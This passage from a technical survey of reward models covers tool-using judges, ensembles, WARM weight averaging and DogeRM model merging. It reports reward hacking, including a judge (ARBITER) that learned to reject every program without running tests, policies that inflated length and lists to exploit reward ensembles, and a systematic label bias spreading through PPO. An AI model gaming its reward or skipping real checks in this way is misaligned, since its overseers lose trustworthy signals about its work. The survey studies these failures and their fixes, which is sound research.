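| RM-R1 32B, text only | 75.6 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 78.4 |

Being able to run code did not help Qwen3-8B until it was trained to do so. The trained model, TIR-Judge, beat the text-only judge of similar size on all six benchmarks. It matched the 32-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness and beat them by 8 points on IFBench, but they did better on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Code execution can thus make up for a fourfold difference in size on some tasks, mainly those where a program can check a requirement or result.

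These judges also differ in their training data and starting models. For a fairer test, Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

A code interpreter also can't look up facts. On the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, although it beat Claude on mathematics by 84.1% to 74.9%.

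In best-of-n sampling on competition mathematics and a difficult coding benchmark, answers selected by TIR-Judge scored 3.9 to 6.7 points higher than those selected by RRM. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with TIR-Judge.

### ARBITER: a judge that stopped testing the code

Rewarding correct verdicts can also teach a judge to avoid its tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Beyond the Verdict*, where they trained ARBITER, a judge for competitive programming. ARBITER is given a problem and a program, but not the official tests or a correct solution. It can write and run its own tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code.

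In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether ARBITER correctly accepted or rejected the program. Reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%.

The judge learned this shortcut because 85% of the 20,000 training programs were faulty, so it could get 85% of the possible reward by rejecting every program without testing it. Running tests took effort and added little reward. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would have concluded that the judge was improving.

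Deng and colleagues fixed this by giving most of the reward for evidence. When ARBITER rejects a program, it must also submit a script that prints an input on which the program fails. In one case, a faulty program for a game assumed it could buy its next wins in order of price, although the problem fixed the order. With costs of 7, 10 and 2 in a repeating cycle and a budget of 34, the program reported three wins when only two were affordable.

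The training system runs the script, confirms that the input is legal and compares the program's output with that of a correct solution. For a faulty program, the reward builds up as follows:

| What ARBITER achieves | Reward added |
|---|---|
| It rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Its script runs | 0.05 |
| The input obeys the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| It names the correct type of failure | 0.05 |

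Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00, because no single test can prove that a program has no bugs. On the training data, a judge that rejected everything without a script would now earn an average of about 0.04 instead of 0.85, and one that accepted everything would earn 0.15.

With this reward, ARBITER found a working counterexample for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6% for the same 35-billion-parameter model with tools but no training, and 16.1% without tools. Deng and colleagues also built a test set of 900 programs, a third of them correct, from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Accuracy there rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Rejecting every program would score about 67%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, still found counterexamples for more of the faulty programs, 75.7%, without running any code.

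Rewarding counterexamples also improved ARBITER's reasons, or at least kept them tied to evidence. ARBITER writes a diagnosis of each program but isn't rewarded for getting it right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of these diagnoses and found 83% correct. ARBITER's counterexamples worked in 71.6% of cases with a correct diagnosis, but in only 10.3% of cases with an incorrect or empty one. The reward therefore makes spurious correctness less likely when ARBITER rejects a program, but not when it accepts one.

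Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 whenever ARBITER accepted a faulty program. On the hard problems in their test set, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that ARBITER recognised fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

ARBITER chooses well among finished programs. On LiveCodeBench problems with 64 candidate programs each, a random choice was correct 66.2% of the time. A scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series raised this to 68.0%, and the strongest earlier verifier reached 73.7%. ARBITER reached 82.6% with one judgement per program, close to the maximum possible score of 86.3%, since the remaining problems had no correct candidate. The comparison favours ARBITER somewhat, because the other figures come from published results on different samples of programs and the methods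 used different amounts of computation.

### Policies trained with tool-based rewards

Deng and colleagues used ARBITER to select and revise programs but did not train a policy on its rewards. The clearest evidence about training comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They built Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and travel services, each with its own database and tools. The policy is given a task, such as changing an order, and its reward depends on whether it succeeds.

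They compared three ways of deciding this. In the first, GPT-5 reads the record of the policy's actions. In the second, a program compares the database before and after and checks the final answer. The combined version gives the program's findings to GPT-5, which then makes the decision. Wang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with GRPO and tested them on three benchmarks that they had not used in training:

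| Policy | Who decides the reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| | Language model | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| | Program | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| | Both | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B | No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | Language model | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| | Program | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| | Both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
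| | Language model | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| | Program | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| | Both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The combined reward did best or tied for best in every comparison. On BFCLv3, it beat the better of the other two by about 5 to 9 points. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, training with either check alone lowered the τ²-bench score, while training with both raised it. MCP-Universe scores are low throughout, and some of the differences are due to a single task.

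A language model that sees only the actions may count an order as changed when the database shows that it wasn't. Program checks sometimes fail a policy that did everything right, because the simulated applications contain bugs and requests can time out through no fault of the policy. GPT-5 can recognise such cases from the record. Wang and colleagues describe program checks as better than the language model alone, but their results support this only in part, since program checks led to lower scores on MCP-Universe at every size. The version that combined the two also gave a small reward for partial success, which the program-only version did not, so comparing these versions doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence available to the judge.

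*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the tool for each training prompt. The model can pick a tool from its library, write a new program to check answers, or download a specialised reward model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For a mathematics question, it might extract the final number and compare it with a reference answer. For a conversation, it might use a preference model.

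They trained two policies with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. The averages over nine benchmarks were:

| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen3-8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Generative reward model (8B) | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Checks that people chose for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
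| GPT-5 as a judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Feng and colleagues report gains of 10.4% and 61.9% over the untrained policies. The lead over GPT-5 as a judge was 1.8 points for one policy and 1.3 for the other. Well over a third of the Qwen3 gain came from one grade-school mathematics test, where the score rose from 32.0 to 93.7. The test only accepts answers in a particular format, so part of that improvement probably came from the policy learning the format.

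The same test exposed a weakness in scalar reward models. Feng and colleagues describe the Skywork model in the table as state of the art on RewardBench 2, yet the Qwen3 policy trained with it scored 0 on the test. The policy had started writing every answer in the format of a different mathematics dataset, and the reward model didn't penalise this. A short program would catch the mistake. RLAR's checks also had access to reference answers, which a scalar reward model doesn't normally use, so its advantage comes from extra information as well as the choice of tools.

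None of these studies compared its method with DPO or another direct-optimisation method. Peng and colleagues used DPO only to test their labels. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on preference pairs labelled by RewardAgent and, separately, on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The policy trained on RewardAgent's labels did better on several benchmarks, which suggests that tools can improve preference data even when the policy trains without a separate reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning with a tool-based reward model beats DPO on the same data.

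### Wrong outputs, delay and cost

A reward model that relies on a tool will repeat the tool's mistakes. Li and colleagues showed this by altering the tool outputs that Themis received. For a question about the weather in New York, they changed the report from sunny to raining, which should make the answer "sunny" count as wrong. Across such cases, the scores mostly followed the altered reports. This confirms that Themis uses its tools, but a persistently faulty weather service would also lead it to reward false answers, which a policy could learn.

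RLAR adds a risk because it chooses reward models partly by their published descriptions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this by writing a misleading one. RLAR's safeguard compares a downloaded model's new description with the original documentation, which wouldn't reveal that the original was false.

The judge can also be inconsistent when the tool is right. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the program's findings on 100 task records and had them judge each record five times. GPT-5.1 changed its decision on 9.2% of the records, and Qwen3.5, an open model, did so on 23.7%.

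Te calls usually add delay, which depends on the network and on how long a program takes to run, but long reasoning between calls can add more. Over 50 steps of ARBITER's training, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of attempts the system abandoned, nearly all because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. A constant penalty for long successful attempts fixed the delay but eventually reduced the number of counterexamples, so Deng and colleagues switched the penalty on and off. TIR-Judge avoided the problem by learning from short examples, and it took no longer than the text-only judges it was compared with.

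The cost depends on how often a large model reads the responses. In Agent World Model, the combined check cost about $1.80 per training step for up to 1,024 attempts, or roughly $170 for a full 96-step run. RLAR used 23.7 million tokens from a commercial model and 72 GPU hours for an 80-step run, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours when GPT-5 judged every response. Once RLAR has written a checking program, it can apply the program to thousands of responses at almost no cost.

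## Averaging several reward models into one: WARM

One way to reduce a reward model's errors is to train several models and combine them. Models trained on the same preference pairs, but in a different order or from different starting values, make partly different mistakes. An ensemble runs all the models on every response and combines their scores. Weight averaging instead combines their parameters into a single model, so only that model has to run.

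### Combining the scores of an ensemble

For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. If $R_i$ is the score from model $i$ and there are $k$ models, the three combined rewards they tested are

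$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The uncertainty-weighted reward $R_{\text{unc}}$ subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Here are three invented responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
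|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because of a single bad score. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but all three rank the padded answer first.

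The models' scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each model add any constant to its scores for a prompt, so a model might give the lowest score only because its constant is the lowest. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

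Coste and colleagues measured the benefit with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model. When the team reversed a quarter of the training labels, the improvement was about 75%, although the abstract gives a maximum of 70%. With these noisy labels, the mean score still led to overoptimisation, while the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores did not.

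With PPO, the two conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. Disagreement within the ensemble may explain why the uncertainty penalty helped. When PPO maximised the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times during training, so the policy was probably moving toward responses that some of them overrated. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

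### Errors that every member shares

The five models in those ensembles all started from the same pre-trained network. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted more varied ensembles, so they pre-trained T5, a family of language models, five times at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. For summarisation and helpfulness, they used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model.

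The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of familiar responses. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time, a difference their accuracy had not revealed.

This variety made the ensembles better. In tests of best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the starting policy. The selected summary scored higher in 90% of cases when the ensemble's five members came from different pre-training runs, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% on average when a single model made the selection. The simple mean usually did about as well as the conservative rules, unlike in the experiments with reversed labels.

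Policies trained with PPO still exploited weaknesses in the ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training, lists made up roughly half of the policy's answers. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When the reward measured whether a summary was consistent with its source, policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Policies trained against individual members of the ensembles showed the same patterns.

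Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from that data, all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, in which case an uncertainty penalty won't detect the error.

An ensemble of five reward models also needs five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this overhead by putting three scoring layers on a single network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this design reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete models.

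### Averaging the parameters

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the models completely. WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The team starts every reward model from the same pre-trained language model, with the same scoring layer on top, and trains $M$ versions on the same preference pairs with slightly different settings. It then averages each parameter across the versions:

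$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

If one parameter is 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26 in three reward models, it becomes 0.23 in the merged model. The merged model has the same size and speed as any one of them. Training still takes $M$ runs, but developers often do several runs anyway when they search for good settings.

The runs have to differ, or averaging would change nothing. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). They also started runs from checkpoints taken at 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of the same supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging several checkpoints from one reward model run worked less well, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

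Averaging parameters gives almost the same scores as an ensemble when the models are close together. Write each model's parameters as the average plus a deviation, $\phi_i = \bar\phi + \delta_i$. For small deviations, the score changes roughly in proportion:

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) + \delta_i \cdot \nabla r_{\bar\phi}(x,y)$$

The deviations sum to zero, so the last term disappears when we average over all $M$ models. The ensemble's mean score therefore equals the merged model's score, up to an error that grows with the square of the deviations.

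This doesn't settle whether real training runs stay close enough. WARM depends on a property called linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between two models' parameters. At any point on this line, a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from one model to the other, accuracy should be at least as high as the matching mixture of the two models' accuracies:

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

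Ramé and colleagues checked this on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that had not produced the training data. The property held for models that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint, and the merged models' accuracy closely followed that of two-model ensembles. The gains over single models were well under one percentage point.

### Why the models need a shared start

A network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output shows how averaging can fail. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by its input weight and applies relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the products.

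| | Unit 1 (input weight, output weight) | Unit 2 (input weight, output weight) | Output | Output at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | relu(x) − relu(−x) = x | 3 |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −relu(−x) + relu(x) = x | 3 |
| Average of the two outputs | | | x | 3 |
| Network with averaged weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped. Both networks and their ensemble compute $x$, but the network with averaged weights always returns 0. A reward model that failed in this way would give every response the same score. As the weights move from A to B, the output is $(1-2\lambda)^2 x$, which shrinks to zero at the midpoint and then recovers. The deviations are as large as the weights, so the approximation for nearby models doesn't apply.

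The order of units in a layer is arbitrary in large networks too, so two networks with separate pre-training can learn similar features in different places. If they start from the same pre-trained model, most of the useful features are already in the same places in both, and fine-tuning usually changes them only moderately. Starting from the same random values is not enough, because networks trained from scratch move too far apart. Ramé and colleagues also train only the scoring layer first, so that its random initial weights don't distort the rest of the network.

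WARM needs models that start from the same pre-training run, so it can't simply average the most varied ensembles. Eisenstein's group got its best results from ensembles of this kind, whose members had separate pre-training runs. An ensemble can even combine models with different architectures. Its members' scores can also be compared to see how much they disagree, while a merged model returns only one score.

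### Shared features and memorised labels

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters can work better than averaging scores when labels are noisy. They analyse a simplified two-layer reward model in which one layer detects features of the response and the other gives each detected feature a weight. Each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$.

An ensemble multiplies the detector by the weight inside each model and then averages the products. A feature that a given run didn't learn contributes zero for that run, so over many runs the feature's influence is proportional to $p_j$. WARM averages the detectors and the weights separately and multiplies afterwards, so the influence is proportional to $p_j \times p_j$:

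$$r_{\text{ensemble}} \approx c\sum_j p_j\, |z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{WARM}} \approx c\sum_j p_j^2\, |z_j|^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 or −1 according to the correct label, and $|z_j|$ is the strength of the feature. Suppose 90% of runs learn to detect when a summary omits the main point of a post, and 10% learn to associate an unusual word with quality because it appeared in a mislabelled pair. If both features are equally strong, the ensemble gives the useful one 9 times as much influence as the accidental one (0.9 against 0.1). With WARM the ratio is 81 (0.81 against 0.01). A deeper version of the model, with $L$ layers, replaces $p^2$ with $p^L$, which makes the difference larger.

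The analysis assumes that features don't overlap and that each run either learns a feature completely or misses it. Real networks are messier, so the exact square shouldn't be taken literally. To test the general prediction, Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels and compared merged pairs of models with two-model ensembles:

| Pairs used for testing | Accuracy of the merged models compared with the ensembles |
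|---|---|
| Training pairs with reversed labels | Much lower, so they reproduced fewer of the false labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs of the same kind | Similar or higher |
| Summaries from new policies | Higher, by up to about 2 points |

We would expect this pattern if averaging weakened memorised details. The small loss on correctly labelled training pairs is also consistent with this explanation, because averaging reduces the influence of any feature that few runs learn, whether it comes from a mislabelled pair or from a rare but genuine sign of quality.

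### Results on summarisation

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR. They had a large language model, PaLM-L, choose the better summary in each training pair, and trained ten smaller reward models on its choices. They ranked the ten by accuracy on summaries from new policies and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. They compared WARM with the top two individual models from the same ranking, so the selection didn't give WARM an unfair advantage.

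In the best-of-n experiments, one starting policy generated up to 8 summaries per post and the other up to 1,000. A control reward model, larger than the ten and pre-trained separately, consistently gave higher scores to the summaries WARM selected than to those selected by the best single models or a two-model ensemble. Averaging six models helped more than averaging two. PaLM-L preferred WARM's selections to randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time.

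For reinforcement learning, the team used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The control reward rose higher and collapsed later with WARM than with a single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, because the policy could move further from its starting point before the reward became unreliable.

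The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps with a reward model averaged from six. PaLM-L preferred its summaries to the starting policy's in 99.8% of comparisons, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4%.

That last win rate is impressive, but PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so any mistaken preference it had would be counted as quality. The larger control model gave similar results, but it was also from the PaLM family, and no human evaluators compared the summaries.

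The win rate also doesn't measure WARM's advantage over a large ensemble, because Ramé and colleagues limited the ensembles to two members to save computation. Even two averaged models produced a much higher control reward in reinforcement learning than a two-model ensemble, which is surprising because the two methods had such similar accuracies.

### WARM against other defences

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes WARM in a comparison with newer models. The paper proposes EPPO, which monitors energy loss in the policy's final layer. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values that enter this layer minus the sum of those that leave it. It tends to rise during PPO, especially for responses that exploit the reward model, so EPPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when energy loss departs from its original level.

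GPT-4 compared the answers of a Llama-3-8B policy trained with EPPO to those of policies trained with other methods. The table gives EPPO's share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points, so a smaller number is better for the competing method:

| Competing method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
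| Single reward model with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble, worst-case score | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted score | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

On average, WARM did about as well as the two conservative ensembles, although it runs only one reward model. It did better than the mean-score ensemble, which it is supposed to approximate. But a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty also did about as well as WARM, and it needs only one training run. These comparisons are indirect because Miao and colleagues compared each method only with EPPO, their own proposal, so a direct comparison between WARM and the KL penalty could turn out differently.

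*UMM-RM* (2025) uses averaging inside a single reward model. It turns an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, in which some layers have several parallel versions that can specialise during training. After training, it merges the experts back into one dense network. Earlier reward models of this type kept their experts separate and sent each input to some of them, which usually made scoring slower. Merging avoids that slowdown, as it does in WARM. Because the experts come from the same original network, they also have the kind of shared starting point that averaging needs. But they learn from the same preference data, so merging doesn't remove mistakes they all learn from it.

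### A bias in the labels themselves

The errors in the label-corruption experiment were random, and each run memorised them somewhat differently. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested WARM on a systematic bias. In its preference data, the better responses also tended to contain an irrelevant feature. The judge chose these responses for their quality, but reward models trained on the choices also learned to favour the feature.

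During PPO with WARM, the feature spread to essentially all of the policy's responses. It spread more slowly with two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, but the policies trained with them also improved much less in quality. The experiment shows that WARM offers little protection when a policy links quality with the bias, though Hahm and colleagues built that link deliberately, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in ordinary training.

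The reason is visible in a simple model of the scores. Suppose that model $i$ gives a response the score $g + s + e_i$, where $g$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that all the models learned from the labels, and $e_i$ is an error specific to that model. If the specific errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $M$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

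With $s = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error falls from 1.25 for one model to 0.42 for six. It never falls below 0.25, however many models a developer adds. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove $s$ either, because every score contains it. Averaging parameters has the same limit. If every run learns a feature, then $p = 1$ and $p^2 = 1$, so averaging doesn't reduce that feature's influence.

Optimisation can make this worse, because the policy learns to write responses with a large $s$. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give length as an example. If every reward model scores long summaries higher, their average will too.

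Reducing an error that all the models share requires information that they don't all have. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on labels from different groups of annotators, which could weaken a mistake that only one group makes, but they didn't test this. One could also merge a reward model with a model trained for a different task, which may have learned things that aren't in the preference labels.

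## Merging a reward model with a specialist model: DogeRM

A reward model trained on general chat preferences can be weak at judging mathematics or code. Preference pairs from those fields would help, but collecting them takes annotators who can follow a proof or find a bug. Language models fine-tuned for mathematics or code are much easier to find, since developers publish many of them online. In *DogeRM* (domain knowledge merged reward model), Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merge one of these models into a general reward model without further training.

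### How the merge works

The specialist and the reward model must come from the same pre-trained network, as in WARM. Their final layers do different jobs, because the specialist predicts the next token and the reward model produces a score. DogeRM builds the merged model part by part:

| Part of the network | Source in the merged model |
|---|---|
| Transformer layers | Weighted average of both models |
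| Embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), for tokens both models have | Weighted average of both models |
| Embeddings for tokens that only one model has | That model |
| Final layer | The reward model's scoring layer |

For every averaged parameter, the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{RM}}$$

Suppose that a parameter was 0.50 after pre-training. Mathematics training raised it to 0.70 in the specialist, and preference training lowered it to 0.46 in the reward model. With $\lambda = 0.35$, the value Lin and colleagues used for their main results, the merged parameter is

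$$0.35 \times 0.70 + 0.65 \times 0.46 = 0.544$$

Adding the weighted changes since pre-training to the pre-trained value gives the same number ($0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.20 + 0.65 \times (-0.04)$). The merged model keeps 35% of the specialist's change and 65% of the reward model's. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more of the specialist's change but moves the network further from the one the scoring layer was trained on.

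### Results with LLaMA-2

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model from LLaMA-2 7B on UltraFeedback. They merged it with two public mathematics models, MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B, and with a code model they fine-tuned themselves. They tested each merge on RewardBench and on Auto-J Eval, a set of response pairs that GPT-4 labelled. For best-of-16 selection, a LLaMA-2 chat model wrote the answers to GSM8K and to MBPP, a set of beginner Python problems.

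| Test | Reward model alone | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With the code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench: code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench: chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| RewardBench: safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| Auto-J: mathematics | 84.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
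| Auto-J: code | 76.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Auto-J: other | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, best of 16 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | |
| MBPP, best of 16 | 17.2 | | | 17.2 |

The mathematics models raised RewardBench accuracy in mathematics by 11.4 and 17.0 points. All three specialists raised accuracy on code by 5 to 7 points, and MetaMath raised it more than the code model did. Lin and colleagues conclude that each kind of specialist helps most in its own field, but on RewardBench this clearly holds only for mathematics. (Their text gives the code gains from the two mathematics models as 5.2 and 5.8 points, which doesn't match the scores in their table.)

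One problem that the reward model got right only after merging was to calculate how many times a bucket must be lowered to empty several wells. The correct program rounds up the number of trips for each well, while the faulty one rounds it down. Merging also introduced a few new mistakes. In one, the merged model preferred a program that computed the derivative of a polynomial but left a stray zero at the front of the answer.

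The Auto-J gains are less impressive than they look. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs. If those are the actual sizes, the merged models rank only one more pair correctly in mathematics and three to five more in code.

The merge lowered the hard chat score by 2 to 3 points and the safety score by about 1. Lin and colleagues don't consider these losses significant. But the reward model scored below 50% on both even before the merge, so its safety judgments were already poor and became slightly worse.

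In best-of-16 selection, both mathematics merges raised GSM8K accuracy by more than 5 points, while the code merge made no difference on MBPP. Lin and colleagues point out that even a perfect choice among the 16 programs would have helped little. They sampled the programs at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for mathematics, so the candidates were probably very similar.

The DogeRM paper repeats the mathematics test with a public reward model based on Mistral. Merging raised its accuracy on RewardBench mathematics from 55.0% to 85.0%, but raised the GSM8K score after best-of-16 selection only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Part of the difference may arise because RewardBench pairs a reference solution with a wrong solution by GPT-4, so a reward model could identify many of the correct solutions by style. Style would probably help less in best-of-16 selection, where one model writes all the candidates.

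A reward model can also be merged with two specialist models. With weights of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the LLaMA-2 reward model, the merged model reached 85.2% accuracy in mathematics and 83.0% in code. The GSM8K score was 39.5%.

### Choosing λ

DogeRM needs no preference pairs for training, but it needs a few in the target field to choose $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues describe the Auto-J pairs as a validation set for this purpose, so the Auto-J scores aren't an independent test. Merging was a much better use of this small dataset than fine-tuning the reward model on the Auto-J mathematics pairs, which raised RewardBench mathematics only from 68.2% to 68.7% and didn't help with GSM8K.

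DogeRM tests values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommends staying between 0.2 and 0.5, since accuracy on RewardBench dropped at high values. It also reports the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. As $\lambda$ grew, this gap first widened and then narrowed in mathematics. In code it narrowed throughout, even though accuracy at 0.35 was higher than without merging. Narrower gaps do no harm in best-of-n selection, but they could slow reinforcement learning, because Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance slows it.

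Another way to give a reward model specialist knowledge is to train it from a different starting model. With the same preference data, Malik and colleagues got 71.6% on RewardBench 2 mathematics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and 61.7% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama one. The Qwen version did worse on safety, scoring 79.8% against the Llama version's 89.6%. This approach requires a new training run, whereas DogeRM reuses existing models.

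### Adding sight to a text reward model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to images in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. Their specialist is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which consists of a Llama 3.1 language model, a vision encoder and an adapter that connects the two. They merge its language layers with those of a text-only reward model, also built on Llama 3.1. The merged model keeps the vision model's encoder and adapter and the reward model's scoring layer.

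They compared weighted averaging with three methods that work on changes since pre-training. Task arithmetic subtracts the pre-trained weights from each fine-tuned model to get its task vector, and adds the scaled task vectors back to the pre-trained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2), \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

(The paper's own formula leaves out $\theta_{\text{pre}}$.) The other two methods try to stop the task vectors from interfering with each other. The table applies each method to the parameter from the earlier example, which started at 0.50 and changed by +0.20 in one model and −0.04 in the other:

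| Method | What it does | Merged parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Keeps half of each change | 0.58 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | Keeps both changes in full | 0.66 |
| TIES, $\lambda = 1$ | Drops the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total change, and averages the changes in that direction | 0.70 |
| DARE with task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate | 0.66 on average |

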